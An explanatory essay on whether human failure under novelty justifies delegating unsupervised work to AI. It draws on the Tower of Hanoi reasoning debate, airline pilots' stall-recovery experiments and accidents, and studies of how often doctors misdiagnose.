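# Human performance under novelty as a benchmark for AI autonomy

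## What does the reply that "humans also fail" claim?

The "humans also fail" reply is an argument about how much work people should let AI systems do unsupervised. Critics often point out that these systems fail in unfamiliar situations, and conclude that a human has to stay in charge. Defenders answer that humans also fail in unfamiliar situations and employers still hire them, so such failures are no reason to keep the work from a machine.

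In *Out-Of-Distribution Checks*, the software developer Jason Gorman (2026) makes a recent version of the criticism. He gives the reliability of one step in an automated job as R = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − P), where C is the probability that the AI model gets the step right and P is the probability that a check catches the error when it does not. If C and P are both 0.9, a single step comes out right 99% of the time, but a run of a hundred such steps is entirely right only about 37% of the time. Automated checks catch only the errors that somebody foresaw, so P never reaches 1. Gorman proposes using people to catch the rest, because they can recognise something as new and learn from very little data. Those who reply that "humans also fail" dispute that people are as good at this as Gorman supposes.

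### Generalization, out-of-distribution input and delegation

Generalization means using what one learned in some situations to act well in others. Someone who learned to drive in a small hatchback and then drives a hired van safely through a foreign town has generalized.

Psychologists and machine-learning researchers mean rather different things by "generalization". The psychologists Thalmann and Schulz (2025) define it as using earlier knowledge to respond to new objects, and they distinguish two kinds. In the easier kind, the object is new but its features are familiar, as when someone guesses which family a stranger belongs to from their nose and hair. In the harder kind, a person applies an abstract pattern to new material. For example, seven-month-old infants who have heard syllables in the order A-B-A can recognize the same order in syllables they have never heard.

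To a machine-learning researcher, generalization usually means accuracy on new data. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that the classical theory assumes the new data come from the same source as the training data and have the same statistics. The theory's mathematical guarantees hold under that assumption and barely apply outside it. A spam filter that sorts next week's mail correctly has therefore generalized in the machine-learning sense, even if that mail contains nothing a psychologist would call new. Someone who claims that people generalize and machines do not can easily mix the two senses, crediting people with the psychologist's kind and faulting machines for lacking it after they have passed a test of the machine-learning kind.

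An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data a model was trained on. Suppose a phone app learned to identify garden plants from summer photographs. If its owner points it at a bare shrub in January, the app may well name the wrong plant with complete confidence, even though it identified the same shrub correctly in July.

An engineer can inspect the training set of a small app. This is harder with large language models because their developers seldom disclose the training data, and Ilievski and colleagues warn that test questions may have leaked into it and inflated the models' scores. Nobody can list a person's training data at all. It is therefore more useful to speak of novelty, meaning a mismatch between a situation and what the person or system has learned to handle.

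Delegation is giving a task to an agent that decides and acts without needing approval for each step. For example, parents who leave a babysitter in charge for the evening have delegated, unless they require a phone call before each decision.

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call to fix problems, even at night. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a plan by Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, to make AI agents the first responders. The agents would investigate and repair what they could, and would wake a human only for something "genuinely novel". The plan therefore depends on the agents' ability to tell when a problem is novel.

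### Three grades of novelty

Novelty comes in three grades. An unexpected event is a familiar kind of event that happens at an unforeseen moment. A rare event is a familiar kind that people seldom encounter. An unprecedented event is one for which nobody has a procedure.

The on-call engineer can meet all three kinds of event. A disk that fills up at four on a Sunday morning is unexpected, but the fix is on the first page of the handbook. A fault that turns up once in ten years is rare, and although the handbook covers it, nobody on the team has ever used that page. If two automated systems begin to undo each other's repairs in a way that no one has seen before, the event is unprecedented and the handbook doesn't help.

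Suppose the company now reviews its Sunday-morning disk failures and finds that engineers mishandle one in five. That rate mostly reflects how alert they are just after waking, and the engineer who wakes most slowly might be the team's best diagnostician. The rate therefore gives little idea of how the same people would handle the two interfering systems, where recalling a procedure quickly doesn't help and someone has to invent one.

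The figure is even less useful for comparing the engineers with an AI agent. The agent does not sleep, and it may have trained on so many handbooks that neither the full disk nor the ten-year fault is novel to it. If it then fails on the unprecedented event, the engineers' failures with full disks do not excuse it, because those failures occurred at a different grade of novelty.

### The puzzle exchange of June 2025

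The best-known recent use of the reply concerned the Tower of Hanoi, a children's game with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

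They took this as a sign of possible fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning. Within days, people replied that they could not do the puzzle either. The clearest example is Lawrence Chan's *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). Chan writes that he would almost certainly make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves by hand, and that he would write a short program instead. By the paper's logic, he says, he lacks generalizable reasoning too. When he reran the test, the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved partly as he would have. With nine or more disks, its responses described the full list as too long to work out and gave the correct algorithm, but then included a wrong list of moves anyway.

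Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks on these grounds since the 1990s, anticipated the reply. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he concedes that many people fail with eight disks, but answers that this is why we invented computers. His second essay, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, lists the human comparison first among objections to the Apple paper. There he argues that we have every right to expect machines to do what we cannot, since cars have more stamina than people and calculators do not make arithmetic mistakes. He also complains of a "bait and switch" in which the industry promises a technology that will transform the world, but when it errs, its defenders ask for the leniency that people get.

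Chan and Marcus do not really disagree about the facts. Both accept that language models fail at long Hanoi problems and that people do as well. Marcus compares the model with ordinary software, which solves the puzzle perfectly, and finds it a step backwards. Chan compares it with a colleague who knows when to reach for a computer, and asks why anyone should judge the language model stripped of the tools that it normally has. (Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people is a separate question, and a large one.)

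Iman Mirzadeh, a co-lead author of the Apple paper, had a different objection, based on how the models failed. They were given the procedure and still could not follow it, which Mirzadeh took as evidence that their internal process was not logical. Showing that people fail at a similar rate does not answer this, since two agents can get the same score for quite different reasons. In a message that Marcus published, Mirzadeh also denied ever having argued that models are unintelligent because they have limits and people have none.

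It is also doubtful how much the Tower of Hanoi tested novelty. An agent that gets 999 of every 1,000 moves right has a probability of 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%, of completing the ten-disk puzzle without a mistake, however familiar the puzzle is. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the view that such slips explain the failures. In that experiment, the disks' labels were shuffled so that a memorised solution would be useless, and accuracy fell with length as expected if small random errors accumulate. Shojaee and colleagues had resisted a similar explanation, noting that with eight disks the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255, and that one model still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its output. Neither observation rules out an accumulation of slips, though the second shows that random sampling of words was not the whole cause.

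Another of the Apple puzzles, River Crossing, is better evidence about novelty. It asks the solver to ferry pairs of people over a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce about 100 correct Hanoi moves in a row, but went wrong after about four moves of a River Crossing problem that needs only eleven. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger examples of River Crossing are scarce on the web and so rarely appeared in the model's training data. They could not inspect that data, so this is a guess, but it fits the results.

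Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the same puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the Apple team had penalized models for not solving unsolvable cases. The team dropped those cases, but the models' failure on the eleven-move version still stands.

The reply is older than the Apple paper. Before GPT-4 came out, a blogger arguing with Marcus about the language model GPT-3 gave a five-year-old the questions Marcus had used to trip it up. The child got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. The blogger argued that a five-year-old has all the parts of an adult's brain and does what adults do, only less well. Silly mistakes therefore cannot prove that GPT-3 lacked some special faculty for modelling the world, and a larger model might make fewer of them. The blogger gave that wider theory close to even odds.

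One child is a small sample, but the argument needs only one. It concerns what a system might become, so it doesn't justify delegating work to the system now. People don't leave a five-year-old in charge of a house, and scoring slightly below a five-year-old is no reason to give a machine that responsibility.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got language models to complete the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Their system splits the task into single moves, has several small agents vote on each one, and accepts an answer once it leads every rival by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, and the wrong votes all go to a single rival, the correct move wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). With p at 0.99 and k at 4, the chance of getting every move right is about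 99% if the agents err independently, compared with practically zero without voting.

Tools make a similar difference. According to *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), leading models of early 2026 still collapsed on long chains of out-of-distribution reasoning without tools, but did much better when they could write and run code. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blames the Apple result on a training quirk in now-obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have it. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suspects that newer models have raised the limit, mostly without learning the underlying algorithm. By the time they spoke, an OpenAI reasoning model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt.

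### The premises and the two uses

Chan and the blogger were arguing about whether language models can reason. People who use the reply to defend delegation need a longer argument, which runs like this:

1. People fail under novelty.
2. We delegate to people all the same.
3. AI systems fail under novelty no worse than people do.
4. So failure under novelty is no bar to delegating to AI systems.

The reply can make a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is only that failure under novelty does not by itself disqualify an AI system. It needs only the first two premises. If failing in unfamiliar situations made every agent unfit for unsupervised work, people would be unfit too, and hardly anyone believes that. The critic has to give a further reason, such as how often the system fails or how much damage its failures do.

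In the strong use, the defender concludes that AI may therefore be trusted with the work. This requires the third premise, established for the particular job and the particular grade of novelty. It also requires that whatever makes us willing to delegate to fallible people holds for the machine too, a premise missing from the list. Marcus's answer about cars and calculators is aimed at the strong use. It doesn't refute the weak use, since one can want machines to outdo people and still admit that a single failure is not conclusive.

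Examples of people failing under novelty are easy to find. Thalmann and Schulz describe an experiment in which people and rats learned to sort images into two categories, once by a simple rule and once by a blend of two features that no simple rule captures. People and rats learned both equally well. Shown new images, the rats did about as well as before on both, while the people did much worse on the blended categories. Thalmann and Schulz attribute such failures to an excessive fondness for simple rules. Yet they also report that people combined two patterns correctly on the first attempt after practising each only on its own. Because examples are easy to find on either side, the strong use of the reply needs the rate at which people fail at each grade of novelty, out of all the occasions on which they met it, including those that went well and left no record.

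The second premise accurately describes what we do, but our reasons for doing it matter. The parents who left the babysitter in charge also left a telephone number, and they probably asked another family about her first. Evidence for this premise would cover the training and testing that institutions require of people who work alone, the help available to them, and who is responsible for mistakes. It would also have to show whether institutions tolerate human failure because people mostly cope, or because until recently there was no alternative to people. If the reason was the lack of an alternative, that tolerance is not a precedent for tolerating failure by machines.

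The claim that AI fails no worse than humans needs the most careful evidence because it is a comparison. People and AI systems have to face the same tasks, which must be new to both. Thalmann and Schulz ask researchers to define the ability in advance and measure it with tasks from several domains that no human or machine participant has seen before. The puzzle exchange adds the condition that both sides have comparable tools. Chan with a laptop would beat a language model without one, and a language model with a code interpreter would beat Chan with a pencil, but neither result would show which copes better with the unfamiliar.

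"No worse" also has to cover what happens after a mistake, as well as how often mistakes occur. An engineer and an AI agent might each mishandle one unprecedented fault in ten. If the engineer usually realises that something is wrong and wakes a colleague, while the agent keeps repairing the wrong thing until morning, the agent is the worse choice for the night shift despite the equal failure rate.

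## How do airline pilots perform when an upset takes them by surprise?

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in flight simulators, which makes them a convenient group for measuring how well people handle novelty. Researchers can give every pilot the same emergency and count both those who cope and those who don't, which they can't do with accident files.

Much of this research concerns upsets, in which an aircraft unintentionally reaches an attitude or airspeed that threatens loss of control. In training material from ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency, an aircraft is in an upset if its nose is more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, if it is banked more than 45 degrees, or if its airspeed is wrong for the conditions, even at smaller angles.

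### What a stall is

The upset in most of these experiments is an aerodynamic stall, which has nothing to do with the engines stopping. A wing produces lift by meeting the air at a slight upward angle, the angle of attack. The lift is

L = ½ρV²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed, S the area of the wing and C a coefficient that grows with the angle of attack. When an aircraft slows down, the pilot can keep the lift constant by raising the nose, which increases C. If the airspeed drops from 220 knots to 145, for example, C has to grow by a factor of (220/145)², or about 2.3.

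Increasing the wing's angle of attack adds lift only up to a critical angle. Beyond it, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, so lift falls and drag rises steeply. Pulling the nose up further makes this worse. To recover, the pilot first lowers the nose, which reduces the angle of attack and lets the air flow smoothly over the wing again. The aircraft loses height as a result, so a pilot near the ground may be reluctant to lower the nose.

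Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (2014), contrast the current stall recovery procedure with an older technique, in which pilots added thrust and tried to lose as little height as possible. Under the procedure the major manufacturers have since agreed on, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle, pushes the nose down until the stall warning stops, and then levels the wings and adjusts the thrust. On many airliners the warning is a stick shaker, which rattles the control column as the wing nears the angle at which it stalls.

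### Surprise, startle and reframing

Surprise is a mismatch between events and expectations, while startle is a bodily reaction to a sudden, strong stimulus. A pilot can experience one without the other. In an example from Inside Science, a science news service, lightning can startle a pilot flying through a storm but should not surprise them. A fault that develops slowly and quietly may surprise a pilot without startling them.

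Landman, Groen and colleagues explain in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017) how surprise can disrupt a learned skill. People interpret information through a "frame", a set of linked knowledge and procedures that fits the situation they believe they are in. A pilot who believes an approach is routine has the procedures for a routine approach in mind, which don't include the stall procedure. If the instruments then contradict that frame, the pilot has to replace it, or "reframe", before the right procedure comes to mind. Reframing takes deliberate reasoning, which stress impairs, so the pilot may remain confused or settle on a new frame that is also wrong.

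EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that startle and surprise together can make pilots discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) judge the observed impact of startle to be small at best and do not recommend training aimed at it. A startle reflex lasts seconds at most, whereas a pilot's misunderstanding of what is happening can last until the aircraft crashes.

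### The same stall with and without warning

Landman's team designed their experiment to isolate the effect of surprise. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, flew a simulator in the Netherlands. After a briefing on the recovery procedure, they practised on eight upsets, four of them stalls. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once with warning and once without, and the order varied between pilots.

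For the announced stall, the researchers told the pilot that something would stall the aircraft after three minutes, when it crossed a landmark. For the surprise stall, they pretended that a separate part of the session, on illusions of motion in flight, had begun. They asked the pilot to start a climb over a landmark and pay attention to how it felt. About five seconds before the landmark, the pilot had to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, so he was looking away from the instruments when the stall began. Both times, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the trim, which sets the aircraft's resting attitude, moved nose-up without the pilot noticing.

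The researchers derived four criteria from the FAA's recovery procedure and checked them against the simulator's records:

| Step in the recovery | Announced stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down promptly and long enough to avoid a second stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
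| Use nose-down trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot met more of the criteria in the surprise stall than in the announced one. Six met the same number, and five met three fewer. The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots' surprise ratings rose from 1.4 to 8.4. Startle ratings rose much less, from 1.2 to 4.3, and anxiety ratings hardly changed.

Yet all twenty pilots recovered, and none came near the aircraft's critical safety limits. On average, they lost only 12% more height in the surprise stall (1,693 feet, compared with 1,508). One pilot's record helps explain how adherence to the procedure could suffer so much more than the outcome. He pushed the nose fully down about six seconds after the tailwind began, but corrected a steepening bank at the same time. He failed the criterion because it required him to push the nose down first, even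 though he was doing what the aircraft most needed.

The slower responses are weaker evidence than the missed steps. A pilot who is reading a sickness scale has to look up before responding, and Landman and colleagues accept that this distraction probably affected the timings. Their pilots had also practised only briefly. Half of them missed the third step even when they knew that a stall was coming, so thorough training might have protected them from the effect of surprise. Each pilot flew alone, while an airliner has a second pilot who might notice a mistake.

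### A surprise on the way to Washington

Schroeder and colleagues had earlier tested a larger group with a more realistic surprise. They briefed 45 airline pilots, each qualified on some version of the Boeing 737, on the new recovery procedure. The pilots then flew a simulated approach to Reagan National Airport near Washington. They believed the approach was for getting used to the simulator and expected to break off the landing at 480 feet. At about 2,100 feet, a tailwind of 74 knots built up within five seconds and stalled the aircraft.

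Again, all 45 pilots recovered, but only 10 strictly followed the procedure. Nineteen completed the most important step, holding the nose down until the stick shaker stopped. About half used the rudder pedals, which the procedure deliberately leaves out.

Some pilots recovered only just in time. With two of the three aerodynamic models the researchers were comparing, the average pilot lost about 600 feet. One pilot banked to 73 degrees and lost nearly 1,700 feet in a stall that began about 1,950 feet above the ground, which left him roughly 250 feet. A low crash rate is also hard to infer from 45 recoveries. Even if one pilot in twenty would crash in this scenario, a group of 45 would all recover about one time in ten (0.95⁴⁵).

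The pilot who came so close to the ground was saying "get the nose down, get the nose down" throughout, but failed to do it. He said afterwards that he had known what to do and could not make himself do it. This doesn't fit the reframing account very well, because he seems to have understood the situation correctly and had the right procedure in mind, but still did something else.

Old habits could explain part of this, because many of the pilots had spent years learning to power out of a stall. They also faced the surprise stall before they had practised the new method in the simulator. Landman and colleagues point out that the study had no announced version of the same stall for comparison. The 10 out of 45 therefore reflects a mixture of surprise, old training and lack of practice. After instruction, the average pilot recovered to the desired standard when he knew the stall was coming.

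### Known emergencies in an unfamiliar form

An emergency, such as a stall, can surprise a pilot by its timing or by looking different from the ones in training. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams studied this with 18 working Boeing 747 pilots. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarised the results in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). All 18 pilots responded correctly to every emergency that matched their training. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

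Geven's explanation is that pilots in ordinary drills know which emergency is coming, so they practise the response without practising how to recognise when it applies. By this account, the perfect scores showed that the pilots could carry out the responses but gave little evidence of whether they would know when to use them.

This experiment is closer to a test of generalization than the two stall experiments are, because the pilots already had the necessary knowledge and had to apply it to a case that looked different. Its results suggest that a human baseline depends heavily on how the test presents the problem. If a researcher compared an AI system with these pilots on textbook emergencies, the human baseline would be error-free, but small changes to the same emergencies would make it much lower.

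In an experiment with 56 airline pilots, untypical safety events led to more errors and slower responses than a random selection of events did. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected*, airline pilots in one small study took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. The failure was presumably less novel to the test pilots, whose job involves dealing with strange aircraft behaviour.

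### Colgan Air 3407

In two accidents in 2009, surprised crews did not recover the aircraft. In the first, a familiar warning came when the crew did not expect it.

On the night of 12 February, Colgan Air flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, was approaching Buffalo with the autopilot on. The two pilots did not notice that their airspeed was falling. The stick shaker went off to warn of an approaching stall, and the autopilot disconnected. Lowering the nose would have prevented the stall, but the captain pulled the control column back and the wing stalled. The stick pusher then automatically moved the column forward to bring the nose down, but he pulled against it. The first officer retracted the flaps, which the stall procedure did not call for. About half a minute after the first warning, the aircraft crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

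The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identified the captain's response to the stick shaker as the probable cause. Its investigators thought that the way he moved the controls suggested startle and confusion, and went against his training. They also criticised the training, which had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall.

This was an unexpected event, in the sense used for the on-call engineers. Airline pilots all practise the response to a stick shaker, so the captain did not have to invent one. He made much the same mistake as many of the pilots in the simulators, but he was close to the ground and kept pulling back on the controls.

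### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France 447 faced a rarer problem, in a form they had never practised. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the flight from recorders that searchers recovered from the Atlantic floor two years after the crash.

An Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 31 May 2009. Shortly after 2:00 the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots took over. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The displayed speeds became inconsistent, and one fell from about 275 knots to 60.

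The co-pilot who was flying made large control movements to stop the aircraft rolling. He also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. A stall warning sounded briefly. His colleague said they had lost the speed readings, began reading out computer messages, and then noticed that they were climbing. He asked the flying pilot several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

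At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again, this time for 54 seconds without a break. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. The flying pilot selected full thrust and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, then began to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was dropping at some 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, and all 228 people on board died. The original fault, a wrong speed reading, had lasted no more than 61 seconds on any display.

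The design of the stall warning made the pilots' task harder. At measured speeds below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning stopped. If the pilot then correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he seems to have reacted by pulling up again, which stopped the warning.

The event was rare for this crew but not unprecedented. All three pilots had practised the written procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous fifteen months. However, the exercise simulated a failure shortly after take-off, and some Air France pilots recalled that it came without any warning messages. The real failure happened in cruise and produced a stream of messages, none of which identified the airspeed as the problem. The co-pilots' stall exercises were also set at lower altitude, and they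 had known to expect a stall. Like the 747 pilots in Casner's experiment, they did not recognise a problem they had practised in another form.

The BEA attributes the first sharp pull on the controls partly to startle but finds the continued pulling much harder to explain. It suggests that the pilot, who had wanted to climb before the failure, may have carried out that plan more or less unconsciously. Later he may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast, because he mistook the shaking of the stall for the effects of high speed. The guidance bars on his display also reappeared and at times indicated a nose-up attitude. These explanations are compatible with the view of Hancock and colleagues that startle matters less than surprise, since startle could explain only the first few seconds and the pilot's actions over the following minutes could have come from misunderstanding the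 situation.

Air France pilots reported nine other incidents of lost airspeed readings between May 2008 and March 2009, and the airline later found six more in its flight data. The BEA studied earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise and found that crews generally did not carry out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and that most of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Even so, their aircraft stayed close to their flight paths, and nothing serious followed. Nearly all of these crews failed to follow procedure, as the crew of flight 447 did, but only the crew of flight 447 failed to keep the aircraft flying.

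### What certification assumed about crews

Before approving the A330, regulators rated a loss of airspeed readings as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would steady the aircraft, quickly work out what had failed and apply the procedure. The BEA concluded that the Air France 447 accident did not support this assumption. If a crew loses control of the situation at the start, it may never reach the diagnosis that the rest of the safety plan relies on.

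A similar assumption contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The aircraft had an automatic system, MCAS, that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor measured a high angle of attack. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died.

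Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. They assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and immediately counter it with the normal controls. They expected that if the movement continued, the pilots would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes cutting off the electric motor that moves the tail. Boeing therefore rated this hazard "major" as well.

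In 2019, the NTSB examined Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. It found that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by making the tail move, without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. On the accident flights, the same fault also set off the stick shaker and produced alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The airline crews had to deal with several symptoms at once instead of the one clear symptom the test pilots had, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider the combined effect on pilots of all the alerts a failure would produce.

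The failure was nearly unprecedented for the Lion Air crew because Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. But the runaway stabilizer procedure did apply, and another crew had used it on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely, with an off-duty pilot helping in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew's airline had received information about the fault after the first crash, so for them the failure was rare but no longer unprecedented.

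These cases complicate the premise that we delegate to people even though they fail in novel situations. Regulators and manufacturers relied on crews partly because they had overestimated how crews would perform. After accidents exposed the error, Boeing redesigned MCAS, and aviation authorities began to require training in full stalls and in handling surprise. Anyone who cites aviation as a precedent for tolerating failures by AI systems would also have to account for these corrections.

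### Practising for surprises

Casner advises instructors to vary the emergencies and sometimes to take pilots by surprise. An experiment at Delft University of Technology tested whether this helps. Twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a model largely unfamiliar to them.

Ten of the pilots practised each failure several times in a row after the instructors had told them what would happen. The other ten flew the same number of practice runs in mixed order, with changes in the wind and in the side and timing of the failures. Before each new problem, they knew only that something would go wrong.

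The pilots then faced both problems in one flight. The right engine lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each failure on its own, but not the combination or the landing it required. At low speed the remaining controls could not counter the uneven thrust, so a pilot had to land unusually fast or use very little power.

Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four came down elsewhere and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group reacted to the loss of control by adding power, which made the uneven thrust worse. Thalmann and Schulz describe people who could combine two separately practised patterns at the first attempt. Most of these pilots could do so only if their practice had been varied.

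But the two groups performed about equally well when the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a problem unrelated to the practice. The varied practice apparently taught the pilots how uneven thrust works but did not make them better at handling surprises in general. The groups were small. The test also came soon after the practice, so it is unknown how long the benefit lasts.

Of these experiments, only the Delft flight comes near the unprecedented grade, and even there each of the two failures was familiar. The others mostly presented known events at unexpected moments or with an unfamiliar appearance, so they offer little guidance on how pilots would handle an unprecedented failure, such as the loss of all hydraulic controls on United Airlines flight 232 in 1989.

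A comparison with AI depends just as much on what is counted. In the surprise stall of Landman and colleagues, 14 of 20 pilots (70%) did not begin by pushing the nose down, but all 20 recovered. None of the 45 pilots in the Washington scenario lost the aircraft either. If an AI system crashed in one surprise stall out of ten, its developers could not excuse it by citing the 70%, because that figure measures the pilots' first response rather than crashes.

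## How often do doctors misdiagnose unusual cases?

Researchers have to stage unfamiliar events for pilots, but doctors meet them in ordinary work. Medicine therefore provides far more cases than the simulator experiments do, although its failures are harder to count. Researchers can see within about a minute whether a pilot recovers from a stall, but a wrong diagnosis may not come to light until months later at another hospital, if it does at all.

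### What counts as a diagnostic error

Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, use "diagnostic error" to mean a failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of a patient's health problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. A correct diagnosis can therefore still involve an error if the doctor reaches it too late or never tells the patient.

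Estimates of diagnostic error depend on how researchers define a "timely" diagnosis. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) gives a plausible range of 8.4% to 47.7% for the proportion of colorectal cancers that doctors miss or diagnose late. The low figure comes from counting only long delays as errors, and the high one from including shorter delays.

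The rate also depends on how researchers look for errors. In a chart review, clinicians reread medical records and judge whether the evidence at the time pointed to the right diagnosis. They cannot find errors that left no trace in the record, and a wrong diagnosis can escape notice because several doctors agreed on it, as *Framing diagnostic error* points out. An autopsy can show that all of those doctors were wrong, but hospitals now perform few autopsies, and these cover only patients who died. Malpractice claims cover only patients who sued, who are not a representative group.

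Written test cases are medicine's closest equivalent to a flight simulator, because the answers are known and every doctor faces the same problems. But the error rate depends partly on how hard the researcher makes the cases.

These methods can also lead to different conclusions about why errors happen. *Diagnostic difficulty and error in primary care* (Kostopoulou, Delaney and Munro, 2008) reviewed 21 studies and often traced missed diagnoses to atypical or nonspecific symptoms. A study of closed malpractice claims instead found that problems in the healthcare system contributed to most missed or delayed outpatient diagnoses.

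### The main estimates

*The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) gives a widely quoted estimate that diagnostic errors affect 5.08% of US adults a year in outpatient care, or about 12 million people. The estimate is based mainly on 212,165 primary care visits by 81,483 patients. A computer search picked out visits followed within 14 days by an unplanned hospital stay or another unscheduled visit, since a quick return may mean the first diagnosis was wrong. Reviewers then read a sample of the records and found errors in 20.9% of the visits before a hospital stay, 5.4% of those before another unscheduled visit, and 2.1% of the rest.

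Scaling up these samples gives an estimated 5,126 errors, or about 2.4% of visits and 6.3% of patients. The figure for all adults is lower because about a fifth seek no outpatient care in a given year. About four-fifths of the estimated errors come from visits without a quick return, where the reviewers found only 13 errors in 614 records. If they had found 18, the estimate would have risen from 6.3% of patients to 8.2%.

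Hospital figures are often higher, partly because researchers tend to select patients who got worse. In *Another Step in the Journey to Combat Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, Ahmed and Niven discuss a study by Andrew Auerbach and colleagues (2024) of 2,428 patients at 29 US academic hospitals who had died or gone to intensive care. After reviewing the patients' records, the researchers found a diagnostic error in 23% of cases and judged that errors had harmed 17.8% of the patients. They also judged that errors had contributed to 6.6% of the 1,863 deaths. Jeffrey Schnipper, one of the researchers, warned in a statement from Brigham and Women's Hospital that the study does not show how common errors are in hospitals overall.

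Two more recent studies were not limited to patients who had died or gone to intensive care. One estimated that a harmful diagnostic error occurs in about one in 14 general-medicine inpatients, according to HealthDay's *One in 14 Hospitalized Patients Face Harmful Diagnostic Errors* (2024). In the other, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewers found at least one error in 52 of 347 patients (15%) who entered five Swiss hospitals in 2022. In 40 of those 52 cases, the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis. This resembles the pilots' difficulty with reframing, since a doctor who has settled on one explanation has little reason to test for another.

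Newman-Toker and colleagues instead estimated serious harm, meaning death or permanent disability. For each of 15 dangerous diseases, they multiplied the yearly number of US cases by the proportion of patients who suffer serious harm after a missed or late diagnosis. For stroke, this gives 952,000 × 9.8%, or about 94,000 people. They estimated the harm from other vascular events, infections and cancers in a similar way, which brought the total to 603,000. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of all serious harm to these three groups of diseases, so they divided 603,000 by 0.758 to get 795,000 people a year.

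The plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and a more cautious count of cases gives 549,000. By these estimates, doctors initially miss about 11% of dangerous vascular events, infections and cancers. But fewer than 0.1% of doctor's visits lead to serious harm, mostly because few visits involve these diseases.

Newman-Toker and colleagues add that medical experts generally regard a miss rate of about 0.5% to 1% as acceptable for dangerous diseases. The actual rate is at least ten times higher. As with the certification of airliners, people may tolerate human failure partly because they underestimate how common it is.

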